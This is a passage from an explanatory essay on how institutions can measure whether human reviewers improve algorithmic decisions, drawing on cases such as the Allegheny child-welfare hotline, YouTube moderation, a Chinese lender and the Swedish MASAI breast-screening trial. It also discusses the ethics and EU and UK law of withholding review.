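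The test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. That is only roughly true here, because a patient in hospital may be more likely to get a procedure that then counts as proof that she needed to be there. At these hospitals a different specialist usually decided on the procedure, which reduces the problem.

A follow-up paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), looked for the cases in which people add the most. It compared how well three radiologists and eight algorithms detected a partly or fully collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. On average, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms diagnosed the condition in the same 148 patients, and the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of those in this group who didn't have it. They also wrongly cleared between 7% and 27% of those who did.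 A hospital could send such cases to a radiologist and automate more of the rest, if it considers the extra missed diagnoses acceptable.

When decisions are meant to change outcomes, records alone can't show whether human judgment improved those outcomes. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University who used an algorithm that flagged at-risk students. It proved that the data can be exactly the same whether or not advisers target their help expertly. Good help can even look harmful, because if advisers notice family emergencies that the algorithm misses and help those students most, the students who got help may still have lower grades than the others.

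The researchers therefore also read the advisers' notes. Statistical tests had identified five kinds of help that were related to students' later results in ways the algorithm's data didn't explain. The notes showed that advisers considered students' money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances when they gave such help. One adviser arranged a timetable with classrooms close together for a student whose medical condition made walking long distances impossible.

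### What to log now

Many of these difficulties come from information that an office could have saved cheaply at the time. Besides the file as the algorithm received it, an office that wants to keep later estimates possible should record four things for every case:

- *The provisional decision*, saved before anyone can change it.
- *The routing probability*, meaning the chance that this case had of going to a reviewer. With it, the analyst doesn't have to estimate e(x).
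- *The reviewer*, under a code if necessary. Hoffman and colleagues could not have compared managers without this. Gao and Yin add that reviewers may differ in how much unrecorded information they use, so each may need a separate Λ.
- *The reason*, including anything the reviewer knew that was not in the file.

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, make a similar recommendation to companies whose systems choose content for users. They propose logging at least one item the system could have shown but didn't, along with how likely it was to be shown compared with the item that was. They note that technology firms don't routinely log such probabilities, partly because calculating them takes a lot of computation when there are many items. An office that chooses only between review and no review doesn't have this problem.

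Routing probabilities are useful only if some of them fall between 0 and 1. An office that normally reviews only high-risk cases can also send a random 5% of the others to reviewers. This gives every low-risk case some chance of review, and all high-risk cases are still reviewed, provided the office has enough staff for the extra work.

Reviewers should record reasons when they let a decision stand as well as when they override it. If a reviewer writes "applicant about to lose his job" only when she refuses a loan, the analyst can't find similar applicants whom she approved. A short checklist for every reviewed case would record some of the missing reasons, so the analyst could adjust for them.

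## Glitches, policy changes and review thresholds as evidence

Reweighting old records works only if the analyst knows why some cases got a review and others didn't. Sometimes the reason is an accident or a rule. A software fault may feed reviewers wrong scores, a company may lose its reviewers for a few months, or an office may review only cases above a certain score. Economists call these *natural experiments* because they sort cases into groups much as a trial would, without anyone having planned it. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the groups are otherwise similar.

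### A fault that gave hotline staff wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a statistical tool gave them a score from 1 to 20 for the family's risk. If any child scored 18 or more for the risk of being placed away from home, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

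Some of these scores turned out to be wrong, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Database queries that should have returned facts about a family's history sometimes returned zeros. The right values were still in the county's records, so it was possible to run the model again later and get the score that the worker should have seen. The two scores were usually the same or close. (The recalculated score isn't perfect either, because it sometimes reflects things the county learned after the call.)

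The researchers examined 11,802 calls in which the worker had a real choice, and compared what workers did with what they saw and with what they should have seen:

- *False alarms.* Workers investigated 66% of all the calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that had the label by mistake. So they closed 43% of the wrongly labelled calls, and fewer than 34% of the correctly labelled ones.
- *Scores that were too low.* Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Calls that should have had the mandatory label got an investigation about equally often whatever score the worker saw.
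- *Scores that were too high.* Except at the top of the scale, workers investigated these calls about as often as others with the same displayed score.

The workers had heard the call and could look up the family in the county's data system, where the history was intact. They had also done the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

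This is good evidence, from real calls, that the workers resisted wrong advice. A trial that deliberately gave them false scores would have been unethical. But the evidence doesn't measure how much harm they prevented, because "wrong" here means only that the model had faulty inputs. A correctly calculated score is still a prediction. If it were treated as the truth, closing a call with a correctly calculated high score would count as an error introduced by the worker, even if the caller had made it plain that the child was safe.

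After a worker chose to investigate a call, a social worker visited the family and decided whether to open a case. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those that should have scored higher and for 15% of the others. Workers who had followed the displayed score would probably have missed many families who needed help. However, no visit followed the calls that workers closed, so the study can't show how many errors they missed.

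The 43% is also a poor guide to how many ordinary errors the workers would catch. This fault was unusually easy to notice because the correct history was on another screen. When a model has complete data and is still wrong about a family, the file may contain nothing to alert anyone.

### A lender that brought back its loan officers

If an institution has worked both with and without reviewers, comparing its results before and after the change seems simpler. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has recommended whether to lend, how much and at what rate, and a loan officer has made the final decision after meeting the applicant online for about half an hour.

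Comparing profits across the three periods would be a mistake. The company brought people back because regulators had capped interest rates. It could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults, so its AI refused too many applicants. The officers were new hires, not the ones who had worked there before 2021. Any change in profit after mid-2023 could be due to the cap, the new staff, the economy or the review.

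Chen and colleagues don't attempt that comparison. They estimated what each of 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024 would have earned on the AI's terms. The officers lent more than the AI recommended, for longer and at lower rates, and the AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of these loans. On average, the officers' decisions earned less than the AI's would have, by 0.495% of the amount lent, but the median difference was almost zero (0.02%).

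The average depends on an assumption about the loans the AI would have refused. The 2025 version assumes the company would have charged those borrowers the AI's recommended rate, which was often very high. When Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented the study again in May 2026, they used the average rate on the previous month's loans instead. The result changed from a loss of 0.495% to a gain of 0.209%.

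Neither version measures what review achieved. Both assume that a borrower would have defaulted or repaid in the same way on the AI's terms, even if the AI would have refused him a loan. So when an officer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the calculation attributes much of the loss to the AI as well. The sample also leaves out everyone the AI would have accepted but an officer refused.

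The study is more useful for showing when officers do well. They did better than the AI on loans where their notes mentioned support from the borrower's family, and worse when the borrower came from their own hometown. In July 2024, the company began to judge officers on their default rates as well as on the number of loans they approved. Chen and colleagues found that a shared hometown was associated with about 1.6 percentage points less profit before the change. After it, the gap was 0.3 points, which could be chance. That suggests the new policy curbed favouritism, though by then the officers also had six months' more practice.

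### YouTube with fewer reviewers

YouTube's software flags videos that may break its rules, and a person normally decides whether to remove them. In March 2020, with the pandemic keeping reviewers at home, YouTube announced that its systems would start removing some videos without human review. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives the company's removal counts for the next quarter. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) gives the share of appeals that succeeded.

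| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

If the first quarter's share of removals had held, YouTube would have reinstated about 84,000 videos in the second quarter. It's tempting to blame the other 77,000 on the missing reviewers. But YouTube changed several other things at the same time:

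- It chose to remove more. In areas such as child safety and violent extremism it accepted lower accuracy, and removals there more than tripled. So the software's provisional decisions changed along with the review.
- It mostly stopped giving strikes for videos removed without review. A strike can stop a channel from posting for a week or more, so the owners of these videos had less reason to appeal.
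- It put extra staff on appeals.

The new policy began in March, so the first quarter isn't a clean baseline either. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, a video reinstated in one quarter may have been removed in an earlier one.

The count is probably also far too low. YouTube says its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by software in a normal quarter. Not all of those would have been removed automatically in 2020, and reviewers may wrongly clear some. Still, reinstatements rose by only about 120,000. Fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal, and people who appeal are not a random sample of those whose videos were wrongly removed.

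Who appeals can also change the success rate. In early 2020, owners appealed 3% of removals and won 25% of the time. In a later quarter for which Google gives figures, they appealed about 5% and won 15% of the time. The reinstated share of all removals was almost the same in both periods, at just under 0.8%, so the lower success rate doesn't mean that removals had become more accurate.

Having people check a random sample of videos would give a better measure, but the pandemic disrupted that as well. YouTube uses such a sample to estimate how many views go to videos that it should have removed, and it acknowledges that it was short of people to check the sample in late March and early April. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, reports that Facebook couldn't always offer appeals that spring and couldn't calculate how common nudity and graphic violence were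 on its platforms. An emergency that leaves a company without reviewers is likely to leave it without people to count the errors too.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has since changed its review process on purpose, but the results are no easier to interpret. In early 2025 it raised the level of confidence its software needed to remove a post, added layers of review in some cases, and relied more on user reports for less serious violations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), mistakes in the United States fell by half, but outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from the added review.

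Meta is now replacing reviewers with AI, which already did half of its content review by June 2026, Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that staff complain of wrongful removals, while Meta's tests show the new systems making 13% fewer mistakes than people. Those tests compare AI with people, so they don't show what people would add by checking the AI. Meta's measurements are changing too. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), nudity on Instagram appeared to become more common because the company had changed the training and workflow of the reviewers who label its samples. Meta also plans to use AI for that measurement.

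A company can learn much more from such a change if it doesn't make the change everywhere at once. Suppose it stops reviewing Spanish videos in July but keeps reviewing Portuguese ones, and the same auditors check a random sample of removals in both languages. Wrong removals rise from 2.0% to 2.9% in Spanish and from 2.2% to 2.5% in Portuguese. The Portuguese figures suggest that the Spanish rate would have risen by 0.3 points anyway, so ending review accounts for 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points. This method is called *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is more believable if they did so in the months before July.

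### Cases just above and just below a threshold

Suppose an office sends a case to a reviewer only if its risk score is at least 70 out of 100. A case that scores 70.1 is hardly different from one that scores 69.9, except that a person reviews it. *Regression discontinuity* compares cases just above and just below the threshold to estimate the effect of review there. Comparing all reviewed cases with all unreviewed ones would be misleading, because the reviewed cases are riskier.

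Suppose an audit finds these error rates in the final decisions, with 10,000 cases in each band:

| Risk score | Reviewed? | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 65 | No | 4.0% |
| 65 to 70 | No | 5.0% |
| 70 to 75 | Yes | 4.0% |
| 75 to 80 | Yes | 4.8% |

The simple averages are 4.5% without review and 4.4% with it, so review appears to do almost nothing. The analyst instead works out the error rate on each side right at 70:

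1. Below the threshold, the error rate rises by 1 point from the middle of one band (62.5) to the middle of the next (67.5). Continuing the line for another 2.5 points of score adds half as much again, which gives 5.5% at 70.
2. Above the threshold, the rate falls by 0.8 points from 77.5 back to 72.5. Continuing the line down to 70 takes off another 0.4, which gives 3.6%.
3. The gap is the estimate: 5.5 − 3.6 = 1.9 percentage points.

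At the threshold, review prevents a net 19 errors per 1,000 cases, although allowing for chance, the figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 28. With only 1,000 cases in each band, the uncertainty range would include zero. In real analyses, researchers use more bands, or single cases, and check whether the answer changes much when they widen or narrow the range of scores.

The method works only if review is the only thing that changes at 70. It fails if 70 is also the score at which the algorithm switches from approving claims to refusing them, because the cases on either side then have different provisional decisions. It also fails if staff can move cases across the threshold, for example by re-entering a claimant's income until the score drops to 69 and nobody has to review the case. An unusual number of cases just below 70 would be a warning sign. So would a sudden jump at 70 in something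 that review can't affect, such as claimants' ages.

Some offices don't follow their own rule strictly. If reviewers see 80% of the cases just above the threshold and 10% of those just below, the review rate differs by only 70 percentage points. Dividing the gap of 1.9 errors per 100 cases by 0.7 gives about 2.7 prevented errors per 100 reviews, for the cases whose review depends on which side of the threshold they fall.

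The estimate holds only near the threshold of 70, because similar cases exist with and without review only around that score. Every case that scores 95 is reviewed. Extending both lines to 95 would give a gap of 2.9 points, but the true gap might be smaller or larger. The algorithm might be nearly always right about such extreme cases, leaving reviewers little to catch, or these might be the most unusual cases, where reviewers are most useful. The estimate also doesn't apply to cases that score 20. It does help an office decide whether to move the threshold to 68 or 72, because those scores are close to 70.

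The Allegheny hotline has a threshold of this kind, and an analyst could compare calls just below a placement score of 18 with calls just above it. But call workers decide both groups, so any difference in outcomes would show the effect of the "mandatory" label and the supervisor's approval, not the effect of having a person decide. The displayed scores also have only 20 steps, so calls that score 17 and 18 may differ quite a lot. The county would do better to use the exact probabilities behind the scores, if it has kept them.

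## The case against withholding review

A trial that withholds review at random deliberately leaves some cases without a reviewer, whereas a software fault or a review threshold does so as a side effect. Opponents of such trials argue that an institution must not do this to people whose income, freedom or health depends on its decisions. Some of their objections concern harm, which careful design can reduce, but one would apply even if nobody were harmed.

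### Review as something owed to each person

Suppose a court cancelled hearings for a random half of its defendants, let judges sentence them from the file, and found that the sentences came out the same. Most people would still say the court had wronged those defendants, because someone facing punishment is entitled to be heard. Opponents of withholding review similarly argue that a woman who loses her benefits is owed a person who considers her circumstances and can answer for the result, regardless of how many errors such reviewers prevent.

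Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, come close to this view. They write about public benefits for two American advocacy organisations, and want people involved in the individual decisions that AI makes. But their reasons are mostly about the harm faulty systems have done to benefit recipients, including ruined credit, less independence, worse health and preventable deaths. They also say that human oversight improves outcomes and cite Green for it, although most of the evidence he collected suggests otherwise. They concede that research doesn't yet show which kinds of oversight work in benefits offices, and ask agencies to monitor whether theirs does. An agency can't do that without comparing reviewed decisions with something, so their position allows for measurement, though not for withholding review.

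The argument from rights depends on the review being real. If a reviewer approves each refusal within seconds, nobody has considered the woman's circumstances, and she loses little when the office stops reviewing. However, an office doesn't have to withhold reviews to find out whether its reviewers open the evidence. And a low count of prevented errors wouldn't refute the argument, since a reviewer can listen carefully and still be less accurate than the algorithm. Where a law promises everyone a review, evidence that it prevents few errors might be a good reason to change the law, but an office isn't entitled to break the promise for a sample of people to get that evidence.

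### Whether anyone knows that review helps

Medical researchers also give some people a treatment and withhold it from others. They usually justify this by *equipoise*, which means that experts are uncertain which option is better. By the same reasoning, if experts do not know whether review helps, researchers who withhold it from some people are not knowingly giving them the worse option.

Whether human review helps is, in general, quite uncertain. Merchants' overrides lowered profits at the American car parts retailer, while hotline workers in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores. But equipoise requires uncertainty in the office that runs the trial. In Dane County, following the tool in every case would have led to much more needless cash bail, so a court there could no longer claim not to know what removing the judge would do.

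Even when experts are uncertain whether review reduces the total number of errors, withholding it can predictably harm some people. In the example with 10,000 cases, withholding review from half would leave about 40 errors that the reviewer would have caught and avoid about 49 that she would have introduced. If the 40 are refusals of benefits to sick people and the 49 are small overpayments, the trial reduces the number of errors but makes things worse for claimants. An ethics committee should therefore ask whether experts are uncertain about the harm to people in the trial, weighted by seriousness, rather than about the number of errors.

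### Consent, appeals and the lottery

People in a trial that withholds review usually haven't agreed to it. Defenders reply that these people didn't agree to the algorithm either, or to reviewers whose work nobody has evaluated. This is a good reply to an office that already leaves most decisions unreviewed and objects only to studying them. It is weaker where the public has been promised review. People can vote out a government whose policy they dislike, but a trial may be over before they hear of it.

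The uncorrected errors also fall unevenly. In the automatic arm, a wrong decision stands unless the person appeals, and some people are much better at appealing than others. Suppose 20 of the 40 uncaught errors affect people who would get theirs corrected 60% of the time, and the other 20 affect people who would succeed only 10% of the time, perhaps because they are ill or don't speak the language well. Then 8 errors remain in the first group and 18 in the second. Full review doesn't remove this unfairness, since the second group already bears most of the errors that reviewers miss, but a trial adds to it. The institution should at least pay for help with appeals and report errors separately for each group.

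Random assignment also means that two claimants with identical files get different procedures, and the only reason the office can give them is chance. If the office has reviewers for only half its cases, a lottery is a reasonable way to share them out, and arguably fairer than reviewing whichever files arrive first. But an office that could review every case can't use scarcity to justify a lottery.

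Some of the resistance may come from a dislike of experiments themselves. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, described a hospital director who wants doctors to follow safety steps when they insert a tube into a vein. He could print the steps on the doctors' badges, hang them on posters, or randomly assign patients to one or the other to see which works better. People often judged the random test inappropriate even though either measure seemed fine when everyone got it. The research included 16 studies across nine subject areas, with 5,873 participants.

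In *The minimum mean paradox*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) replied that averages could produce this pattern even if nobody disliked experiments. Suppose Ann rates badges 5 out of 5 and posters 2, Ben does the reverse, and each rates the experiment as low as the measure they like less. Badges and posters then both average 3.5, but the experiment averages 2. To rule this out, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, had each of 1,955 people rate all three options. Many disapproved of an experiment even though they approved of both policies in it, so the aversion seems to be real.

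Aversion to experiments doesn't account for the objection to withholding review, because opponents of that trial don't accept both of the policies it compares. They already reject decisions made without a person. Aversion is a likelier explanation when an office has left half its cases unreviewed for years without complaint, and people protest only once the office proposes to choose that half by lot.

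### What EU data protection law allows

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit or a loan generally counts, while choosing the discount on a dress doesn't. An automatic arm for significant decisions is therefore unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies:

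- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A public agency would normally need a law authorising such automated decisions. It could recruit volunteers, but consent must be freely given, and a claimant who depends on the agency may be afraid to refuse. A lender could try the contract exception, which requires automation to be necessary, but the trial weakens that argument because people review the other half of the applications. The rules are stricter for health data and other sensitive information.

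Under the contract and consent exceptions, people keep the right to have a person intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. So a lawful trial will often compare review of every case with review on request, rather than with no review.

Naming a reviewer on the file isn't enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend.

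The text of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed recasting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem to have had doubts too. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), their first compromise text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure.

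A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the right but clarifies that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could also have made the decision. This would remove the lender's difficulty. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The law firm Freshfields expects a deal in the first half of 2027. Until then, the existing Article 22 applies.

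### What British law allows

Britain has gone further with the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced the British version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, organisations may generally let an algorithm make significant decisions alone if they inform people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework built on safeguards.

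A British lender that uses only income and repayment records could therefore run an automatic arm. An office that assesses sickness benefits would find it much harder, because it uses health data. It would need either the claimant's explicit consent to the use of all the personal data behind the decision, or a substantial public interest together with a law that requires or authorises the decision. (A contract can take the place of that law.)

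The ICO adds in its draft guidance that spot checks by staff don't count as human intervention, since the person affected has to be able to ask for it. So an office can't drop the safeguard in the automatic arm and audit a random sample instead. Once someone asks for intervention, the organisation has one month to act, or up to three if the case is complex.

The duty to inform people also conflicts with blinding. People in the automatic arm must be told about the automated decision and how to challenge it, which may lead to more appeals. Researchers should therefore count errors before appeals to measure what review prevents, and again after appeals to measure how many people are left with a wrong decision.

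### What the AI Act allows

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

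In late 2026, Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't forbid a no-review arm. Even after December 2027, it won't generally require a person to approve each decision. A trained supervisor who watches the no-review arm and can stop it may be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Institutions will also have to follow the developer's instructions, which may call for a check on every case. Complying with the AI Act also doesn't excuse a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.

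The Act has separate rules for developers who test a high-risk system on real people before selling it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* and *Article 61* require a testing plan and the informed consent of the people involved. Those people can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and it must be possible to reverse the system's decisions. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 141* justifies such guarantees on the grounds that testing may have consequences for individuals. An office that studies its reviewers' work on a system already in use would probably fall outside these rules, but it could adopt them voluntarily.

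### Designs that take less away

Institutions can change a trial to meet some of the objections, though each change also limits what they can learn.

| Design | Does anyone lose a review? | What opponents can still object to |
|---|---|---|
| Add review to a random share of cases that now get none | No | Chance decides who benefits |
| Record the algorithm's decision silently while a person's decision takes effect | No | Use of people's data without consent |
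| Let the algorithm's decision take effect, then review and reverse it | No, but it comes late | Harm during the delay |
| Withhold review only from decisions in the person's favour | Yes, but few would want it | Unequal treatment, cost to others |
| Withhold review but exclude irreversible decisions | Yes | Loss of a right, lack of consent |
| Withhold review with a harm limit and an independent monitor | Yes | Loss of a right, lack of consent |

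Adding review where there was none answers the objections best, because it allows the same comparison as withholding review without taking a protection away from anyone. New reviewers may still change some correct decisions to wrong ones, but the office can protect people from this by letting reviewers change decisions only in the person's favour. An office that already reviews everything can't use this design, and the design doesn't make unlawful automation lawful.

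Silent decisions, the basis of the paired design, suit that office better. Article 22 doesn't prohibit this if a person really makes the decision. But nobody sees how the overridden decisions would have turned out.

Delayed review reveals some of this, because the algorithm's decision takes effect for a while. If review of the 5,000 cases in the automatic arm were delayed by two weeks, about 40 people would live for that time with an error that prompt review would have caught. Back pay can make up for a late benefit, but not for an eviction in the meantime. The delay also has to be long enough for errors to show, which rules the method out for bail. In the EU, the first decision still counts as automated if it takes effect before anyone has looked at it.

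British law already allows delayed review in one setting. Police may omit the four safeguards when this is necessary for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Research isn't one of the listed reasons. The police rules also cover only decisions with adverse effects, which fits the idea of withholding review from favourable decisions first. If an algorithm approves a claim and nobody checks it, the claimant loses nothing unless the office later demands the money back. A trial limited to approvals would measure how many wrong approvals reviewers stop, but not how many wrong refusals.

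Leaving out irreversible decisions, such as deportations, is an obvious precaution, but it means the trial can't measure review where mistakes matter most. A finding that reviewers add little to routine cases wouldn't show that they add little to irreversible ones.

Harm limits and monitoring reduce the damage, but people in the automatic arm still go without review. The simplest limit is to make that arm smaller. Withholding review from one case in ten would leave about 8 errors uncaught instead of 40, though the estimate would be less precise. Someone outside the office should have the power to end the trial, since managers who hope to save money on reviewers have a reason to continue it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want benefit recipients to have a say in how agencies adopt and oversee AI. A panel of recipients could help set the harm limit or reject the trial, which would give them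 more say than people have in most policies, though it wouldn't amount to individual consent.

### Notice and opt-out in Sweden

A large Swedish trial of breast screening shows how some of these protections work in practice. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report on its first 80,033 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Invitation letters and text reminders told women about the study and linked to a website in Swedish and English. Women could opt out at their appointment and get the standard reading by two radiologists. The rest were randomly assigned to a group without being told which, and could withdraw later and have their data removed. The national ethics authority waived written consent.

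The trial removed much less human review than a no-review arm would. In the AI arm, a radiologist read every exam with the program's risk score on the screen, and a second radiologist read the highest-risk exams, so most women lost only the second reader. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI arm and 203 in the standard arm, and they called back 1.5% of healthy women in both. They did 44.3% fewer readings in the AI arm.

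Letting people opt out is a good answer to the objection about consent when the standard procedure is still available, because anyone who values that procedure can keep it. It works less well for benefit claimants, who can't easily stop dealing with the office that pays their rent, than for women offered screening, who can skip it altogether. And if the people with the most complicated cases are the ones who opt out, the trial will probably underestimate how much reviewers help them. Still, an opt-out is far more than the lenders got in Costello and colleagues' trade-credit experiment, since they didn't know they were in one.

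The Swedish researchers also set a safety limit in advance, requiring the AI arm to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, and the standard arm found 5.1. The AI arm could therefore have found about 80 fewer cancers than the standard arm and still met the limit. An office that withheld review altogether would need a much tighter limit, set as a maximum gap between the two arms.

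## Which truth to count against: later outcomes or expert judgement

Even a trial that an ethics committee accepts needs a standard for deciding which decisions were wrong. Some researchers count an error only when later events prove it, for example when a woman whom the readers cleared turns out to have cancer. Others point out that many decisions apply a rule and are right or wrong when they are made. Whether an office was right to refuse a claimant unemployment benefit depends on whether she had worked long enough to qualify, not on whether she later found a job or lost her home.

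### Decisions that only a rule can judge

American unemployment offices already measure errors without waiting for later events. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, every state draws random samples of payments and denials each week, and trained investigators decide those claims again using facts they have verified. Each state checks at least 360 payments and about 450 denials a year. The programme doesn't track what happens to claimants afterwards, because that has no bearing on whether they qualified. *Workers Denied* (2025), a report by the workers' rights group NELP, found that between 9% and 19% of denials over the past ten years were improper.

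These audits depend on how well investigators establish the facts. The investigators didn't interview the claimant in about half of the denied cases, compared with 19% of the paid ones, though they could also ask employers and others. An office also has to decide which facts to use. If an employer gave false information about why a woman left her job, an algorithm may have applied the rule correctly to the file and still refused someone who qualified. The office should use the true facts to measure how many people get the wrong result, but only what the reviewer could have known to measure whether the reviewer was careless.

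Investigators and appeals officials sometimes disagree about a case, and the programme treats these disagreements in opposite ways for payments and denials. If an investigator finds an overpayment and an appeal reverses that finding, the case doesn't count as an overpayment. If an investigator finds that a denial was wrong and officials later reverse that finding, the case still counts as an improper denial in the main rate. An institution that wants to compare wrong approvals with wrong refusals should use the same rule for both.

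The choice of standard can also have large financial consequences. The USDA (2026) put the payment error rate in SNAP, the food-benefit programme, at 10.62% for fiscal 2025. States with error rates of 6% or more will have to pay 5% to 15% of the benefit costs themselves, in most cases from as early as October 2027.

### How to follow cases over time

Other decisions depend on something that nobody can fully establish when the decision is made, such as whether a borrower will repay. Researchers wait for the outcome in these cases, as they did in MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial.

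Researchers first fix how long they will wait for later outcomes, because choosing the period after seeing the results would let them choose the answer. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe a plan to follow every woman for at least two years, then allow six more months for the cancer registry to catch up. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, followed 45,602 women screened in London for 39 months. Two human readers and an arbitration panel caught 93% of the cancers that the original screening had found. That share falls to 68% when cancers that appeared before the next screening are included, and to 48% when those found at the next screening are included as well.

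Researchers link each case to a register that records the outcome. In MASAI, they used the regional cancer registry and checked the medical records of every woman called back. They counted a cancer only if a pathologist had confirmed it from tissue. A study of court decisions would use arrest and attendance records, and a study of lending would use a credit bureau's files. Most studies also need the death register, because a woman who died six months after screening can't be counted as free of cancer for two years.

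If a case has no match in the register, perhaps nothing happened, or the person moved away, or somebody misspelled her name. Warren and colleagues found that the local screening system listed fewer later cancers than national records did, so they added cases from other years to reach the national number. When a woman under 68 had a normal mammogram but no later screening to confirm it, they replaced her with a similar woman who had one. That makes the outcomes more certain, but women who return for screening may differ from those who don't.

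A randomised trial can't replace people like this without undoing the random assignment. It should keep all participants in their original arms, as MASAI did with 342 women whose mammograms the software failed to analyse. The analyst can then calculate the result twice, once assuming every lost case was an error and once assuming none was. If the arms lose different numbers of cases, the analyst should also try the worst assumption for each arm.

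Finally, whoever classifies the outcomes shouldn't know which arm a case was in. Suppose a defendant missed a hearing because he was in hospital. A researcher who hopes to show that judges outperform the algorithm might excuse the absence if a judge released the defendant and count it if the algorithm did.

### What the Swedish trial found

The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis. Its main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts behind the rates.

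| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of all known cancers that screening found, for example 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom the readers didn't call back.

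ecancer describes the interval cancer result as a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The trial's aim was to show that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse. Allowing for chance, its rate was somewhere between 35% lower and 18% higher, so it narrowly passed.

Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (p = 0.031), but this result is harder to interpret than it looks because the AI arm had 420 known cancers and the standard arm had 355. Random assignment should give both arms about the same number, and chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years.

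Some of the others were probably present but undetected in the standard arm and would be found later. If the standard arm had as many cancers as the AI arm, its sensitivity was about 63%, and the AI's advantage was much larger than reported. But some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, in which case finding them didn't benefit the women. Hernström and colleagues found that most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the least aggressive kind of early cancer did not become more common. This makes it less likely that harmless cancers explain the whole gap, but doesn't rule it out. Following both groups through later screenings would help show how many of the missing cancers eventually appear.

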